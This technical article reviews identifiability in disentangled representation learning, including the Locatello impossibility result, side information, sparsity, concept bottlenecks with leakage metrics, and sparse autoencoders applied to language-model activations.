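In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that this holds in general. For any two or more latents z that are independent under the prior, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z (at almost all points).

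The simplest case needs only two latents with the standard prior. Let z₁ be the size of a bird and z₂ its brightness, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and z₂′ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

The probability density of the original pair is exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)/(2π), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation does not change that distance, so the new pair has the same density. The new latents are therefore also independent, each with mean 0 and spread 1, but they no longer correspond to size and brightness.

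| Drawing | Size z₁ | Brightness z₂ | z₁′ | z₂′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A and B differ only in brightness, and B and C differ only in size, but both rotated latents change in each case. Each rotated latent is equally important for the two factors, so its DCI disentanglement score is 0.

A second model can pair the rotated latents with a decoder that first rotates them back and then draws the bird as before. It produces the same drawings with the same probabilities. The drawings alone don't determine which model generated them, so any latents learned from them are entangled with respect to at least one of the two. More data do not help, and neither does requiring a total correlation of zero, because both models meet that requirement.

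A prior that isn't bell-shaped doesn't help either. Locatello and colleagues stretch each latent separately until its distribution is a bell curve, rotate the results, and then undo the stretching. The new latents have the same distribution as the originals, but each one is a mixture of all of them. They note that Hyvärinen and Pajunen reached a similar conclusion in 1999 for nonlinear independent component analysis, the problem of recovering independent sources from nonlinear mixtures of them. Recovery is possible if the mixing is linear and the sources are not bell-shaped.

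The theorem rules out a guarantee for arbitrary data, but a method can still succeed if it happens to be biased toward the right solution. The encoder of a VAE favors some solutions over others because it gives each latent its own spread but cannot represent errors that are correlated between latents. If size can be read precisely from a drawing and brightness only roughly, rotating the latents makes their errors correlated, so the encoder fits the unrotated latents better. A bias like this may explain why Higgins and colleagues found it "very common" for latents to match intuitive factors. But the bias disappears when the two errors are equally large, and it does not depend on which factors people find natural to name.

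### Twelve thousand models

To test how well such preferences work in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, all with the same architecture and ten latents. They combined six methods, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, with six penalty strengths, seven image datasets and 50 random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random elements of training.

The random seed affected disentanglement scores more than the choice of method did. The method explained 37% of the variation in scores on average, and the method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the seed. A run with a good seed and a badly chosen penalty strength often scored higher than a run with a bad seed and a well-chosen strength. This conflicts with the claim by Chen and colleagues that the β-TCVAE is fairly robust to its random initialization.

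Bad runs would be tolerable if researchers could recognise and discard them. This is easy with labels, and Higgins and colleagues had suggested using a small labelled set to choose β. To find a way to recognise bad runs without labels, Locatello and colleagues compared disentanglement scores with quantities computed from the images alone, such as reconstruction error and estimated total correlation, but found no consistent relationship.

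They also tried transferring good settings from a labeled dataset to an unlabeled one. With a new seed but the same dataset and score, the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the score changed too. Chance would give roughly 50%. Even with perfect settings, a user could not tell a good seed from a bad one.

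The experiment also revealed a problem with the penalties. They made the randomly drawn latents less dependent, but people interpret the latents' means, and for most methods these became more correlated as the penalty grew.

The datasets were simple, mostly computer-generated scenes and single objects, and some methods might have done better with other penalty strengths. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), also reports that different scores do not always identify the same models as disentangled. These limitations do not strengthen the label-free claim, because real photographs are harder than these datasets and a user without labels cannot compute the scores.

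### Side information that removes the ambiguity

Latents are identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine them up to harmless changes, such as reordering and rescaling. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues does not specify which assumptions could make latents identifiable. One approach is to observe something besides the image.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) introduced the identifiable VAE, or iVAE, which uses an additional observed variable u, such as the time the data was recorded or the soundtrack of a video. The iVAE assumes that the latents are independent for each value of u and that their distributions vary sufficiently with u. The paper proves that the model is unidentifiable if the prior does not depend on any such variable.

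The bird drawings show why u helps. Suppose that in spring the variance of size is 4 and that of brightness is 1, while in autumn the values are reversed. After the 45-degree rotation, the covariance of the two latents is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 in spring and +1.5 in autumn. Over both seasons these cancel and the rotated latents look uncorrelated, but within each season they are dependent. The rotated solution therefore violates the assumption, and only the original one satisfies it.

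Not every change between seasons rules out the rotated latents. If the season shifted only the average size and brightness and left both variances at 1, the rotated latents would still be independent within each season. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) describes an iVAE with this kind of shift and reports that auxiliary variables can recover the latents up to a linear transformation, which may still mix them.

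The guarantee also assumes ideal conditions, none of which real training meets exactly. According to *I Don't Need u* (2021), it requires infinite data, an infinitely flexible generative model, an encoder that can represent the true distribution of the latents, and an optimiser that finds the best possible solution.

Pairs of inputs are another source of side information. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) trains a model on pairs of images that share the values of some factors and differ in others, without labels for which factors are shared or how many. Drawings A and B form such a pair. Between them, one of the original latents stays the same and the other changes, whereas both of the rotated latents change. Requiring a model to keep some latents fixed within each pair can therefore rule out the rotation. Two video frames taken a moment apart might be a suitable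 pair, but two unrelated photographs would not, because nearly everything differs between them.

A few labels can also help us choose between solutions that the training method already favours, but they cannot guarantee the right one by themselves. If a rotation were the only uncertainty, a single drawing with known size and brightness would determine the angle. But the theorem allows infinitely many other distortions, and for any finite set of labelled drawings, some of these distortions leave the latent values of every drawing in the set unchanged.

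*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) provides a general framework for working out what a given kind of supervision guarantees. It covers labels for some of the factors, pairs of images that share a factor, and pairs in which someone has judged which image has more of a factor. Apart from those that use records such as the iVAE's timestamps, all these approaches still need some human input, if only a sensible way to collect pairs, but they need much less than the 112 attributes per photograph that a bird bottleneck requires.

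### Why sparsity breaks the symmetry

Sparsity can remove the ambiguity without any information about individual factors. Results differ in what has to be sparse. Moran and colleagues proved in 2022 that latents are identifiable if each part of the observation depends on only a few of them, even when the dependence is nonlinear. For example, a bird's eye colour affects the pixels around the eye, and its leg colour affects those around the legs. If the two latents are mixed, each mixture affects both regions, and the pattern of dependence becomes denser.

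Other results assume that the mechanisms behind the data are sparse. Lachapelle and colleagues considered interventions that affect only a few latents, and systems that change over time in which each latent depends on only a few earlier ones. In 2023 they studied sets of prediction tasks in which each task uses only a few latents. The single-cell work mentioned above is also based on sparse shifts in the mechanisms.

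The argument only requires counting nonzero entries. We can write the change between two drawings as a pair of numbers, with the change in size first and the change in brightness second. If some pairs of drawings differ only in size and others only in brightness, the changes look like (1, 0) and (0, 1), with one nonzero entry each. After the 45-degree rotation they become (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), with two each. Only rotations by a multiple of 90 degrees keep the count at one, and those just swap the latents or reverse their signs. The bell-shaped prior looks the same from every angle, but sparse changes lie along the axes that the method needs to find.

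This works only if the factors change separately often enough. If size and brightness changed in every pair, by unrelated amounts, each change would have two nonzero entries before the rotation and almost always two after it, so counting nonzero entries could not distinguish the true latents from the rotated ones. If they always changed by equal amounts, the method would wrongly select a latent that merges the two factors, because the rotation turns the change (1, 1) into (1.41, 0), which has fewer nonzero entries.

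### From images to language models

Since 2025, researchers have applied these theorems to the activations of language models. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a model represents concepts linearly, so that h = Ac, where h is the activation vector, c lists the values of all the concepts in the text, and each column of the matrix A is the direction for one concept. Under superposition, there are more concepts than h has dimensions, so one cannot recover c by inverting A.

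The sparse shift autoencoder works with differences between activation vectors. From the phrase "pretty pink round matte frame" to "ugly grey round metallic frame", three concepts change, while the shape and the object stay the same. Subtracting one phrase's activation vector from the other's cancels everything that stays the same. The autoencoder reconstructs each such difference from as few latents as possible, and it needs no labels for which concepts changed.

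The proof relies on four assumptions:

- The model represents concepts linearly.
- The concepts that ever change within a pair have linearly independent directions, so there can be no more of them than the activation vector has dimensions (typically around a thousand).
- The changes, taken together, cover every direction in the space of these concepts.
- For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed must between them change all the others, and concepts that change together must not do so in a fixed ratio.

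The first three conditions determine the changes up to an invertible linear mixture. The fourth allows the counting argument from Lachapelle and colleagues (2023), which shows that any mixture other than reordering and rescaling increases the average number of nonzero entries. This fourth condition can hold even if every pair changes all but one of the concepts.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the final layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. They measured the average correlation between each concept and its matching latent, where 1 means perfect recovery. The comparison below includes Gemma Scope, a collection of ordinary sparse autoencoders trained at large scale, and a linear probe, a simple predictor trained on concept labels.

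| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Gemma Scope | Linear probe (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The large advantage is on a dataset of single words that Joshi and colleagues built with correlated concepts, where the theory predicts that ordinary sparse autoencoders will struggle. On the four realistic datasets, the gain over Gemma Scope is between 0.01 and 0.09. For the biographies, the reported uncertainty of 0.21 is more than twice the gain. The probe did better on all four realistic datasets, and much better on three, so the identifiability theorem has not yet made up for the lack of labels. Joshi and colleagues present the experiments as support for the theory, not as proof that the method is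 generally better.

In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues look for concepts such that only a few need to change to change a model's behaviour. Their example is a language model that reads short biographies and judges whether each person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants the answer depends on the person's gender. Changing only the gender from female to male turns the answer for an accountant from no to yes. The method assumes that, for every concept, there is some pair of behaviours the model can be switched between by changing that concept alone. It also assumes that the probability of each behaviour is log-linear in the concepts.

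On artificial data with two or three concepts, the method scored 0.89 to 1.0 on DCI disentanglement. In the simplest setting, an ordinary autoencoder had a perfect informativeness score but a disentanglement score of only 0.30. Its latents contained all the information about the concepts, but mixed together, as expected from the rotation argument. However, Goyal and colleagues constructed these data to satisfy their assumption.

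### Can anyone check the assumptions?

Researchers know the concepts in artificial data and can make sure that the assumptions hold, but they mostly cannot do this with a real language model. Goyal and colleagues also studied how Llama-3.1-8B refuses requests, and describe their sparsity assumption as unverifiable in that case.

The assumptions of Joshi and colleagues differ in how easily they can be tested. One can test linearity for any labelled concept, but that provides little evidence about unlabelled ones. The fourth assumption is harder to test, because showing that two unknown concepts don't always change together requires already knowing what they are. The theorem also requires the autoencoder to have exactly as many latents as there are changing concepts, and to allow exactly the true average number of changes per pair. Nobody knows either number for ordinary text. Joshi and colleagues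 used as many latents as the activation vector has dimensions. In a separate test, using more latents than the correct number substantially reduced the match between latents and concepts.

The choice of pairs may matter most. The realistic datasets were existing benchmarks, where people had already paired texts that differ in refusal, sycophancy or a similar property. Joshi and colleagues say that randomly chosen pairs would also work. But two random sentences from an encyclopedia can differ in many concepts, and over a large collection, more concepts could easily change than there are dimensions, which would violate the second assumption.

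Ordinary sparse autoencoders, which work on single activation vectors instead of differences, have a weaker theoretical basis. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that the common TopK type, which keeps only the k most active latents for each input, is not identifiable, though changes to the architecture and the training penalty bring it closer to being so. Researchers often test whether repeated training gives the same result by comparing only the dictionary directions. The paper finds that this is not enough, because two autoencoders can have similar dictionaries without assigning similar latents to an input.

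The classical guarantees for sparse dictionaries require low coherence, meaning that the directions are close to perpendicular. Barez and colleagues think that language models probably violate this condition because their concepts are related to one another. Joshi and colleagues give the example of truthfulness and harmlessness, which are naturally correlated. Barez and colleagues describe recent work that forces the directions to be perpendicular while fine-tuning a language model together with its sparse autoencoder, which makes the features unique and reliably recoverable. However, these features belong to the fine-tuned model and may differ from those the original model used.

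## Disentangled latents compared with concept bottlenecks

Several groups have trained concept bottlenecks and disentangled models on the same images to compare how well their latents match human concepts. Most of the disentangled models were trained with concept labels or other supervision. The experiments therefore mostly show what disentanglement adds to labels, and few test whether it can replace them.

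### How many labels does each method need?

*Is Disentanglement All You Need?* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches on two sets of computer-generated images. The first was a 36,864-image subset of dSprites, the drawings of simple shapes that Higgins and colleagues used. The second was a 14,000-image subset of 3D Shapes, in which each image shows a solid object in a coloured room.

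The disentangled model was a weakly supervised VAE, which learns from pairs of images that differ in only a few factors. Its latents have no names, so the researchers trained a separate predictor to infer each factor's value from them. Both the VAE and the bottleneck needed concept labels for almost 40% of the training images before their average concept accuracy passed 60%. Guessing would be right about 15% of the time on the drawings, whose factors have between 3 and 16 possible values. Overall, the bottleneck needed fewer labels than the VAE.

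The test omitted the fully unsupervised VAE because it uses no concept labels. But someone still has to name its latents after training, which takes labels or inspection. It is therefore unclear whether learning latents first and naming them afterwards takes less human effort than training a concept bottleneck.

Kazhdan and colleagues also tried using only 500 labelled images to extract concepts from an ordinary, already trained classifier. This worked well when the classifier's task required the full concept, such as shape when the task was to name the shape. Accuracy fell as the task depended less on the exact concept values. For example, a classifier that only separates hearts from other shapes does not have to distinguish squares from ellipses. This limit applies to any method that reads concepts from a trained network, including the sparse autoencoder.

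### Factors that change few pixels

A VAE learns by reconstructing images, so representing concepts that change many pixels, which Kazhdan and colleagues call "loud", reduces its error most. To test the effect of loud concepts, they made two versions of the drawings with the same concepts and the same number of values for each. The four possible positions along each axis were far apart in one version and adjacent in the other. With the positions far apart, the VAE learned the other three concepts (shape, size and rotation) much less accurately. The bottleneck was much less affected, because its concept loss does not depend on how many pixels a concept changes.

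In another version, each shape was either green or one other colour, and the VAE's accuracy on colour depended on how different the two colours were. Kazhdan and colleagues think this bias could lead to unfairness. Lowering β in a β-VAE lets the latents encode more small details, such as a bird's eye colour, but large changes still affect the reconstruction loss more.

### Adding concept labels to a disentangled model

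*GlanceNets* describes a model that combines a VAE with a concept bottleneck. Its encoder computes two groups of latents. The concept latents feed a linear classifier, which predicts the output, while the remaining latents only help the decoder to reconstruct the image. For an image x with class y, training maximises

E[log p(x|z) + log p(y|z_c)] − β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|y)) − γ × concept loss.

Here z stands for all the latents and z_c for the concept latents. The first two terms reward accurate reconstruction and classification. The KL term is the VAE's usual penalty, except that each class has its own bell-shaped prior, whose centre is called the class's prototype. The last term uses concept labels where they exist, and γ sets its strength.

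After training, the model rejects an input as unfamiliar if its reconstruction is too poor or its latents lie too far from every prototype. Each limit admits 95% of the training images, so the model would reject between 5 and 10% of the training images.

The experiments compared GlanceNets with concept bottlenecks on dSprites, on images of objects held by a robot arm (MPI3D), and on photographs of celebrities (CelebA). For each dataset, the researchers labelled five fractions of the training images, from 1% to 100%. They measured alignment with a version of the DCI score that uses linear predictors. GlanceNets were better aligned in 13 of the 15 settings, by up to 15 percentage points on dSprites and at least 8 on MPI3D. The two exceptions were on CelebA, with 1% and 10% of the images labelled. Classification accuracy was comparable in 14 of the 15 settings.

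On dSprites, both kinds of model were already very well aligned with 1% of the images labelled, compared with the 40% that Kazhdan and colleagues reported. These percentages are of datasets that differ greatly in size. One percent of the training images in *GlanceNets* is about 5,900 drawings, whereas 40% of the reduced sets is at most 14,700 drawings or 5,600 images of 3D shapes. The two experiments also measured success differently, so neither percentage is a general estimate of how many labels a method needs.

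Disentanglement pressure may not have produced the better alignment. The best results came with β close to 1, the value in an ordinary VAE. *GlanceNets* attributes this to the concept labels, which a β-VAE does not have. The reconstruction term or the separate priors may have helped, but the comparison with bottlenecks does not isolate their effects.

### Leakage on unfamiliar images

The same paper repeats the odd-or-even digit test of Mahinpei and colleagues, using models trained only on fours and fives. It reports leakage as 2 × |accuracy − ½|, so 0% means guessing and 100% means perfect classification.

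In a second test, on dSprites, the models learn shape, size and rotation from drawings that are always near the centre. A linear classifier then predicts from the concept latents which of two opposite corners a drawing is closer to. None of the concepts concerns position, so their latents should not help.

| Model | Leakage on digits | Leakage on dSprites |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | about 28% | 80% |
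| GlanceNet without rejection | about 30% | 98% |
| GlanceNet | about 2% | negligible |

Disentanglement alone did not stop this leakage. Without the rejection step, the disentangled model leaked at least as much as the bottleneck in both tests, even though both models had full concept labels.

Rejection lowers measured leakage largely by construction. The GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the test digits, and the researchers gave each rejected digit a random label, which cannot leak anything. If the remaining 15% had leaked at the original rate of 30%, total leakage would have been only 4.5%. The latents leak as much as before, but the model no longer classifies unfamiliar inputs. That is useful, since a model that has only seen fours and fives should not be classifying a 9. But the experiment did not include a concept bottleneck with a similar filter, so it does not show that preventing this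 leakage requires a disentangled model.

### Is leakage a failure of disentanglement?

Marconato and colleagues argue that it is. They divide the factors of variation into those that the concept latents should represent and all the others, and consider a label Y that depends only on the others. In the dSprites test, the concepts are shape, size and rotation, and Y depends on position. Their measure of leakage, Λ, is how much better the best possible predictor of Y does with the concept latents than without them:

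Λ = max E[log q(Y | concept latents)] − max E[log r(Y)].

Here q is a predictor that uses the latents and r is one that does not. If every concept latent responds only to its own factor, the latents contain no information about position and Λ is zero. So if Λ is above zero, at least one latent must respond to a factor other than its own.

This is compatible with the 98% leakage of a disentangled model, because the model's latents could be disentangled on centred drawings and entangled on all others. The training drawings were always centred, so nothing penalised a latent for responding to position. The proof describes the condition a latent must meet to avoid leakage, but does not provide a way to train such a latent when some factors never vary in the data.

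The argument also applies to familiar images. Suppose a model has only the concepts "fur" and "tail", but a classifier can still tell cats from dogs using the concept scores. Some researchers attribute this leakage to continuous scores, which can carry more information than a yes or no. Marconato and colleagues reply that the extra information must come from another factor, such as the shape of the muzzle, and that a score unaffected by this factor could not leak, however many values it could take. These explanations are compatible, because continuous scores make leakage possible and it occurs when they also respond to the wrong factor.

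The paper also claims that Λ can be zero only if the concept latents contain no information about the other factors, which seems too strong. The proof appears to apply a standard inequality from information theory in the wrong direction. Suppose Y depends only on a drawing's horizontal position, the latents encode only its vertical position, and the two positions are independent. The latents then leak, but Λ is zero. A test with a single label can therefore detect leakage but cannot rule it out.

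### A latent that is disentangled but scrambled

Even a perfectly disentangled latent can be hard to use. Suppose that a latent depends only on the size of a bird, as follows.

| Size of the bird | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the latent | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Colour, pose and background have no effect on this latent, so it is disentangled. It also fully specifies the bird's size, because each value corresponds to exactly one size. But as the bird grows, the latent rises, falls twice and then rises again. A user who assumed that larger values meant larger birds might raise the latent from 4 to 5, which would change the largest bird into the second smallest.

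Marconato and colleagues therefore define alignment as disentanglement plus monotonicity, so each latent must, on average, either always rise or always fall as its factor increases. They justify this by imagining a person who has a knob for each factor and watches the latents while turning one knob at a time. If turning the size knob moves one latent steadily in one direction, the person can name that latent "size" and predict how it will change next. The table above fails this test, while a latent with the values 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 passes. For factors with no natural order, such as shape, they extend the definition to groups of latents that a person can interpret together.

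In practice, encoders are unlikely to scramble a continuous factor completely, because they tend to map similar images to similar values. A latent that rises with size and then falls is more plausible, and it would give two different sizes the same value.

Concept bottlenecks and disentangled models tend to fail different parts of this definition. Training with concept labels raises a bottleneck's score when the concept is present, which sets the score's direction, but the score can also respond to other factors. A VAE trained without labels may separate the factors, but its objective doesn't require a latent's values to follow an order that a person would expect.

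Aligned latents also take less work to name. With ten yes-or-no concepts, naming an aligned representation takes about ten interventions, one per concept. Marconato and colleagues estimate that an unaligned representation could need up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labelled examples, even if it contains the same information.

The scrambled latent also exposes a weakness in the linear DCI score. The correlation between size and the latent in the table is exactly zero, so a linear predictor gives the latent no weight, and the latent doesn't count towards the overall score. If the model's only other latent tracks brightness perfectly, the model's alignment score is 1. The problem appears only in the accuracy of the linear predictions, which *GlanceNets* reports separately as "explicitness". Marconato and colleagues now recommend measuring disentanglement and monotonicity separately.

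### Measuring impurities in both kinds of model

Ordinary disentanglement scores also treat any dependence between latents as a fault. Real concepts are often correlated, and the attributes in the bird dataset are highly correlated, so a latent that captured one attribute perfectly would also predict others. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) proposed two scores that allow for these correlations.

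The oracle impurity score looks for extra information within single latents. For every pair of concepts i and j, a small network learns to predict the true label of j from the latent for i, and the AUC of its predictions goes into a table, π(ĉ, c). A second table, π(c, c), uses the true label of i instead of the latent. With k concepts, the score is

OIS = (2/k) × ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖,

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A score of 0 means that each latent predicts the concepts exactly as well as the true label does, and 1 is the worst possible result.

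In the leakage example with the crow, blackbird, gull and dove, the true label for black wings gives no information about yellow bills, so its AUC is 0.5. The leaky wing score identifies the blackbird and the crow, which raises the AUC to 0.875. If the bill score is exact, this is the only difference between the tables, and the impurity score is (2/2) × 0.375 = 0.375.

The niche impurity score tests for information spread over several latents. For each concept, it removes the latents most correlated with that concept and measures how well the rest can predict it, averaged over different cut-offs. A score of 0.5 means the remaining latents predict the concept no better than chance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

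To compare these scores with older ones, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues created two artificial representations of five yes-or-no concepts. In the pure one, each latent was a random number close to 0 or 1. In the impure one, the exact position within that narrow range encoded the values of the other four concepts. From the pure representation to the impure one, the oracle score rose from 4.7% to 22.6%, while DCI disentanglement fell only from 99.99% to 99.50%. DCI measures which latents a predictor relies on, and using the wrong latents can't improve the prediction of a concept when the right latent already predicts it perfectly. A representation can therefore have a DCI score close to 100% despite severe leakage.

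They then compared bottlenecks, VAEs and several other methods on dSprites, 3D Shapes and a small artificial dataset, but did not train the VAEs on the artificial one. Concept bottlenecks were the purest by both scores. Using labels did not guarantee purity, however. Concept whitening, which uses labels to align a network's activations with concepts, was at least as impure as unsupervised methods by the oracle score.

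Unsupervised VAEs sometimes had purer individual latents than VAEs trained on pairs of images. By the niche score, this order was reversed, and both kinds were less pure than the methods with concept labels, probably because VAEs spread a concept over several latents, none of which matches it exactly. The oracle score also increases when a latent fails to predict its own concept, so a high value for a VAE can reflect missing information as well as leaked information.

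Researchers still use both scores, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), but the scores have known weaknesses. Parisini and colleagues found that the oracle score varied widely when they recomputed it for the same model. It was also well above zero for the rounded, independently trained bottlenecks that they consider free of leakage. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) reports that neither score detects when a model predicts a concept from the wrong part of the image, because both only compare predictions with labels.

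### Does the output depend on the right latents?

A pure latent may still affect the model's output in the wrong way. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, tested this with a simulated aircraft that follows another. Four concepts describe its manoeuvre: lead or lag pursuit, and climb or dive. Exactly two are active at any time. The researchers replaced one concept with its alternative, such as climb with dive, and measured how much the output changed through each latent whose label stayed the same.

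In this test, an iVAE had a perfect DCI disentanglement score of 1.000, but the latents for active concepts accounted for only 47.6% of the measured effect, about what they would if the effect were spread evenly over all four latents. A perfect disentanglement score therefore does not guarantee that the output responds mainly to the concepts that are present. The 47.6% is a share, so it does not measure how large the unwanted effects were.

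A standard bottleneck did no better on the bird photographs. Rountree and colleagues set each of the 112 concept scores to "absent" in turn, and attributes already labelled absent accounted for 58.4% of the total change in the output. Their share should have been small, because the score for an absent attribute should already be close to zero. This holds even when absence is legitimate evidence, as when a missing red patch makes it unlikely that a bird is a red-winged blackbird. The large share suggests that the final layer uses small differences between low scores, as in Mahinpei and colleagues' digit experiment, although tiny effects could also add up over many attributes. A model designed so that absent concepts contribute nothing reduced the share to 8.7%.

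### From computer-generated images to photographs

Most of the evidence for disentangled models comes from computer-generated images, where the generating program supplies a complete list of factors and usually varies them independently. Photographs have neither advantage, and results on them are weaker.

The celebrity photographs are the only natural images in the alignment comparison. On them, GlanceNets were still almost 8 percentage points ahead when every image had labels, but they lost their lead when labels were scarce, which is when an alternative to labels would be most useful. The test also used only 10 of the 40 attributes, chosen because bottlenecks could learn them well, so it provides little evidence about concepts that are hard to learn even with labels.

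The measurements may not transfer either. In the inserted-label test that Parisini and colleagues used to check their own leakage measures, the oracle impurity score correlated with the loss of accuracy at 0.82 on 3D Shapes with independent factors, 0.44 on the bird photographs and −0.06 on photographs of skin lesions. A method that looks purer than another on synthetic images could therefore have no advantage on medical images, and this score might not show that.

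Finally, the concepts people use can affect one another. Marconato and colleagues give the example of metal that changes colour as it heats up. Temperature and colour are separate concepts, but nobody can change the metal's temperature while holding its colour fixed, so the two are entangled in the world itself. Marconato and colleagues accept that GlanceNets cannot handle such cases and that existing alignment scores do not suit them.

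## How sparse autoencoders extract features

A sparse autoencoder is used to find concepts in the activations of an already trained network, whereas a disentangled model learns a new representation of its data. The main argument for sparse autoencoders is the superposition hypothesis, that a layer can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if only a few are present at once.

### More concepts than dimensions

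A layer of 500 neurons has room for 500 directions that are all perpendicular to one another. It has room for far more that are almost perpendicular, and *Toy Models of Superposition* points out that their number can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A network that uses these directions can store many more concepts, but the concepts interfere with one another. Because the directions overlap, the presence of one concept looks like the weak presence of others.

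The same paper shows this arrangement emerging in a tiny network trained to compress five input values into two numbers and then recover all five. The last step was a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. When the inputs were usually nonzero, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each input was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions that pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

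*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example that can be worked out by hand. Suppose a network has a single number to store two concepts, each present independently with probability p. It adds 1 if the first concept is present and subtracts 1 if the second is. A positive total then means the first concept, and a negative total the second. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero and neither is detected. The average squared error is therefore 2p². A network that stored only the first concept would miss the second whenever it occurred, for an error of p, so sharing the number is better only if p is below one half. If p is 0.01, for example, sharing gives an error of 0.0002 instead of 0.01.

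*Toy Models of Superposition* cautions that it is very unclear which findings from toy networks carry over to real ones. But sparse autoencoders may not depend on the superposition hypothesis. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that an accurate, sparse and interpretable description of a network's activations would be useful even if the hypothesis turned out to be wrong.

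### From sparse coding to language models

If each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a large unknown set, finding those directions is an instance of a much older problem called dictionary learning. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) traces it to Mallat and Zhang (1993), who described signals using a few elements from a dictionary with more elements than the signal has dimensions. In 1996, Olshausen and Field learned the dictionary itself from data, without labels. Other researchers later combined this idea with the autoencoder, and from 2021 several groups applied sparse dictionaries to language models.

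Two papers from 2023 made the method popular. One was *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. The other, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, studied two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. It mainly used activations from the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a language model adds its results to. This vector has 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M.

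One feature found by a sparse autoencoder is active only on apostrophes. Removing it from the activations most reduces the predicted probability of the letter "s", which often follows an apostrophe in English. The feature is not active on every apostrophe, because other features cover the ones in "we'll" and "don't".

To compare many features at once, the researchers had a language model describe each feature and then predict from the description where it would be active. Each feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. The sparse features scored better than neurons, random directions and the directions from two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. This advantage shrank in deeper layers and had almost disappeared by the last one. Scores also varied widely between individual features, ranging from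 −0.11 to 0.57 among the first five features in one dictionary.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Take an activation vector x with n numbers and a dictionary of M directions, where M is much larger than n. In the version that Bricken and colleagues introduced, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe it, the encoder computes the latents f and the decoder computes a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

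x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M.

Each row of the matrix W_enc holds the weights for one latent. The encoder takes the dot product of these weights with the activation vector, adds that latent's bias from b_enc, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. A negative bias therefore keeps a latent at zero unless the dot product is larger than the bias's magnitude. The decoder starts from a fixed vector, b_dec, and adds the dictionary directions d₁ to d_M, each scaled by its latent's value.

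Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the original activations and the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the latents. An active latent therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the first term by more than λ times its value. The directions must all have length 1. Otherwise training could halve every latent and double every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents.

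### Three directions in a plane

Consider a layer with only two dimensions that stores three concepts, along directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Suppose training has found these directions, the encoder uses them as its weights, and the biases are zero. Each latent's value before the ReLU is then the dot product of the activation vector with that latent's direction. This value is 1 if the activation vector equals the latent's direction and −0.5 if it equals either of the other two.

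| Concepts present | Activation vector | Before the ReLU | Latents | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) |
| First and second, strength 1 each | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) |
| All three, strength 1 each | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |

With one concept present, the overlap produces two false readings of −1. The ReLU sets these to zero, so the latents are exactly right. With two concepts present, each subtracts 0.5 from the other's latent. The ReLU cannot correct this because both results are still positive, so the autoencoder reconstructs the sum at half its true size. With all three present, the directions cancel and the activation vector is the same as when no concept is present, so no method could recover the concepts from it.

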